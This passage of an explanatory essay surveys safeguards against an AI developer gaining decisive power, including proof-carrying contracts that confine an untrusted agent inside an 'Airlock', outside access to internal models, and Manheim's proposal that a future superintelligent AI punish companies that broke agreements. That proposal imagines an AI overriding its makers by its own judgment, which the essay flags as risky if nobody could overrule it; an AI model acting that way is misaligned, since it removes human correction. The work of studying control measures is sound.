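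Much of this is still at the research stage. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment an emerging field. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology.

### Contracts that check every action

Training can make an AI more likely to keep an agreement, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce one whatever the AI's aims are. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock. Before the agent can take an action, such as making a payment, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, and the Airlock has only the easy task of checking it.

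In simplified form, let *s* be the present situation and *s′* any situation the action might produce. D(s, s′) means that the action could lead from *s* to *s′*, according to an agreed model of what the agent's tools do. C(s′) means that the contract's conditions hold in *s′*. The agent must prove that

for every s′, if D(s, s′), then C(s′)

Some facts may be hidden from the agent, so it must prove this for every present situation consistent with what it can see.

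In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100, including fees, stays within the budget, but it cannot prove this for a cap of €1,150. When it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove that the job is complete, and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

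Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment while it runs, even if the agent is malicious, and they have published computer-checkable versions of their proofs. But the theorems depend on assumptions about the world outside the mathematics. The agent must be isolated so that it can act only through the Airlock. The Airlock's records must describe the world correctly, since a hidden hotel charge could break the budget even if every proof is valid. The contract must also require what the parties want. For example, a contract that called for a flight and a hotel without matching their dates could produce a useless trip.

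An AI agent is much easier to isolate than a company. An agent is a program, and its host can close off every channel except one. A company has staff, offices, bank accounts and many computers, and no host controls all its contact with the outside world. The developer in the running example could let a third party's Airlock hold its dividend money and release it only with proof that the trust had received its share. The guarantee would cover only that money, and it would depend on the company's own profit figures unless outside auditors supplied them. If agents working through independent Airlocks came to handle most of the developer's business, binding the agents would come closer to binding the company.

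The published system covers one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave tests of its practical usefulness for later. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list commitment devices among the systems that agents may need, and expect them to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. But two companies could also use such devices to hold each other to a conspiracy, and a blackmailer could use one to make a threat believable.

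### Keep the enforcers strong

Governments could try to stop the developer from outgrowing everyone else, instead of restraining it directly. Cotra's other proposal would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Police, rival companies and the trustees' auditors could then use the same AI as the developer.

The rule would have to allow very little delay. In the earlier fast-research example, where capability doubles every 12 days, even a two-week delay would leave the developer's AI about 2.2 times as capable as its customers'. An independent inspector would have to confirm that the company was not secretly using anything better. The rule would also have to limit prices and protect access, or the developer could still price out an opponent or refuse to serve it.

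Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer might protect another state's access to its model by placing a copy on protected chips that the state controls. The state could use the model privately but could not copy or alter it, and the developer could not withdraw it. A court with such a copy would not lose its AI by ruling against the developer. The court would still need updates, because if capability doubled every four months, a year-old copy would be an eighth as capable as the latest model.

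Wider access also makes dangerous capabilities available to more people. If Cotra's rule had applied when Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the companies would have had to sell those models or stop using them. Governments could exempt the most dangerous models, but those models are also the most likely to give a company decisive capability.

Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level so that governments could still switch suppliers. But a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe, and nobody knows how to control the gap between rivals with much precision. Slowing the leader might preserve a government's hold over that company without adding to the pressure on the others, while helping the followers catch up would make the race closer.

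*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes relying on the future AI itself as an enforcer. Companies, governments and the public would declare that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed agreement on AI should lose more than they gained. This declaration would probably end up in AI training data. A superintelligent AI that shared ordinary human values would then know that its makers had broken the agreement, and might refuse to reward them or even punish them. A company tempted to cheat would have to consider that risk.

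Let *q* be the chance that the AI would enforce the agreement, G the gain if it did not, and L the net loss if it did. Cheating does not pay when

qL ≥ (1 − q)G

If *q* is 50 percent, the loss needs only to equal the gain, but if *q* is 10 percent, the loss must be nine times the gain.

Manheim recognises that an AI might serve only its makers' intentions and ignore earlier agreements, but thinks that building such an AI would be disastrous for its makers. That is weak reassurance, because a developer that wanted to escape its promises would want an obedient AI and might believe it could control one. The agreement would impose little burden, but Manheim expects it to shift incentives only at the margin. An AI that decided for itself whom to punish would also be dangerous if it misjudged the facts and nobody could overrule it.

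### Which safeguards must come first

A developer that already had decisive capability could accept any of these devices voluntarily, but nobody could force it to or replace a device it had removed. The table starts with the devices that most need to be in place before the shift in power and take longest to prepare.

| Device | When it must be in place | State of development | Who must check it | Main new danger |
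|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that enforce rules | Before the shift, and before the developer buys most of its chips | Parts exist; the full design may need several years | Experts from several states | Control over everyone's computing |
| Shared off switches | Before the shift | An idea without a detailed design | The keyholders | Unjustified shutdowns |
| Law-following AI | Before the shift, and again in each new model | Developers try it, without a strong guarantee | Independent testers with access to the models | Bad laws or mistakes become hard to correct |
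| Outside access to internal models | Before a large gap opens | A proposal | Inspectors inside the company | Dangerous models spread |
| Rivals kept close | Before a large gap opens | True in late 2026, but not by design | Governments and evaluators | Less time for safety |
| Escrowed chips | Before the shift, with regular additions | Speculative, but possible with existing data centres | The custodian and auditors | The host can take hostages |
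| Agreement to punish defectors | Before developers train the decisive AI | A proposal | Nobody, until the AI acts | An AI that punishes people by mistake |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Before the shift for assets the developer might want back; later for new dealings it still wants | Published code, with practical tests still to come | Both parties and the Airlock's host | Reliable conspiracies and threats |

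Proof-carrying contracts come last because they could still be useful after the shift. A dominant developer might want customers to trust its agents, and could bind each agent in a small transaction without giving up its power over anything else. This would reassure the customer but would not help the trust, whose claim arose years earlier and which has nothing more to offer the developer.

Several safeguards should be safer than one, especially if they fail for different reasons. If three each had an independent 40 percent chance of holding, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one held. But escrowed chips, off switches and rule-enforcing hardware could all fail together, because each works only while the developer needs chips that someone else can reach. A better combination would include a different kind of safeguard, such as a law-following AI or a court with its own copy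 of the model.

Simple safeguards are also quicker to build, so they are more likely to be ready in time. At the 10 percent yearly risk assumed earlier, a safeguard that takes six months to build has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, compared with 66 percent for one that takes four years. The trustees should therefore ask for escrow the next time the developer needs money or a permit, and add better hardware when it becomes available.
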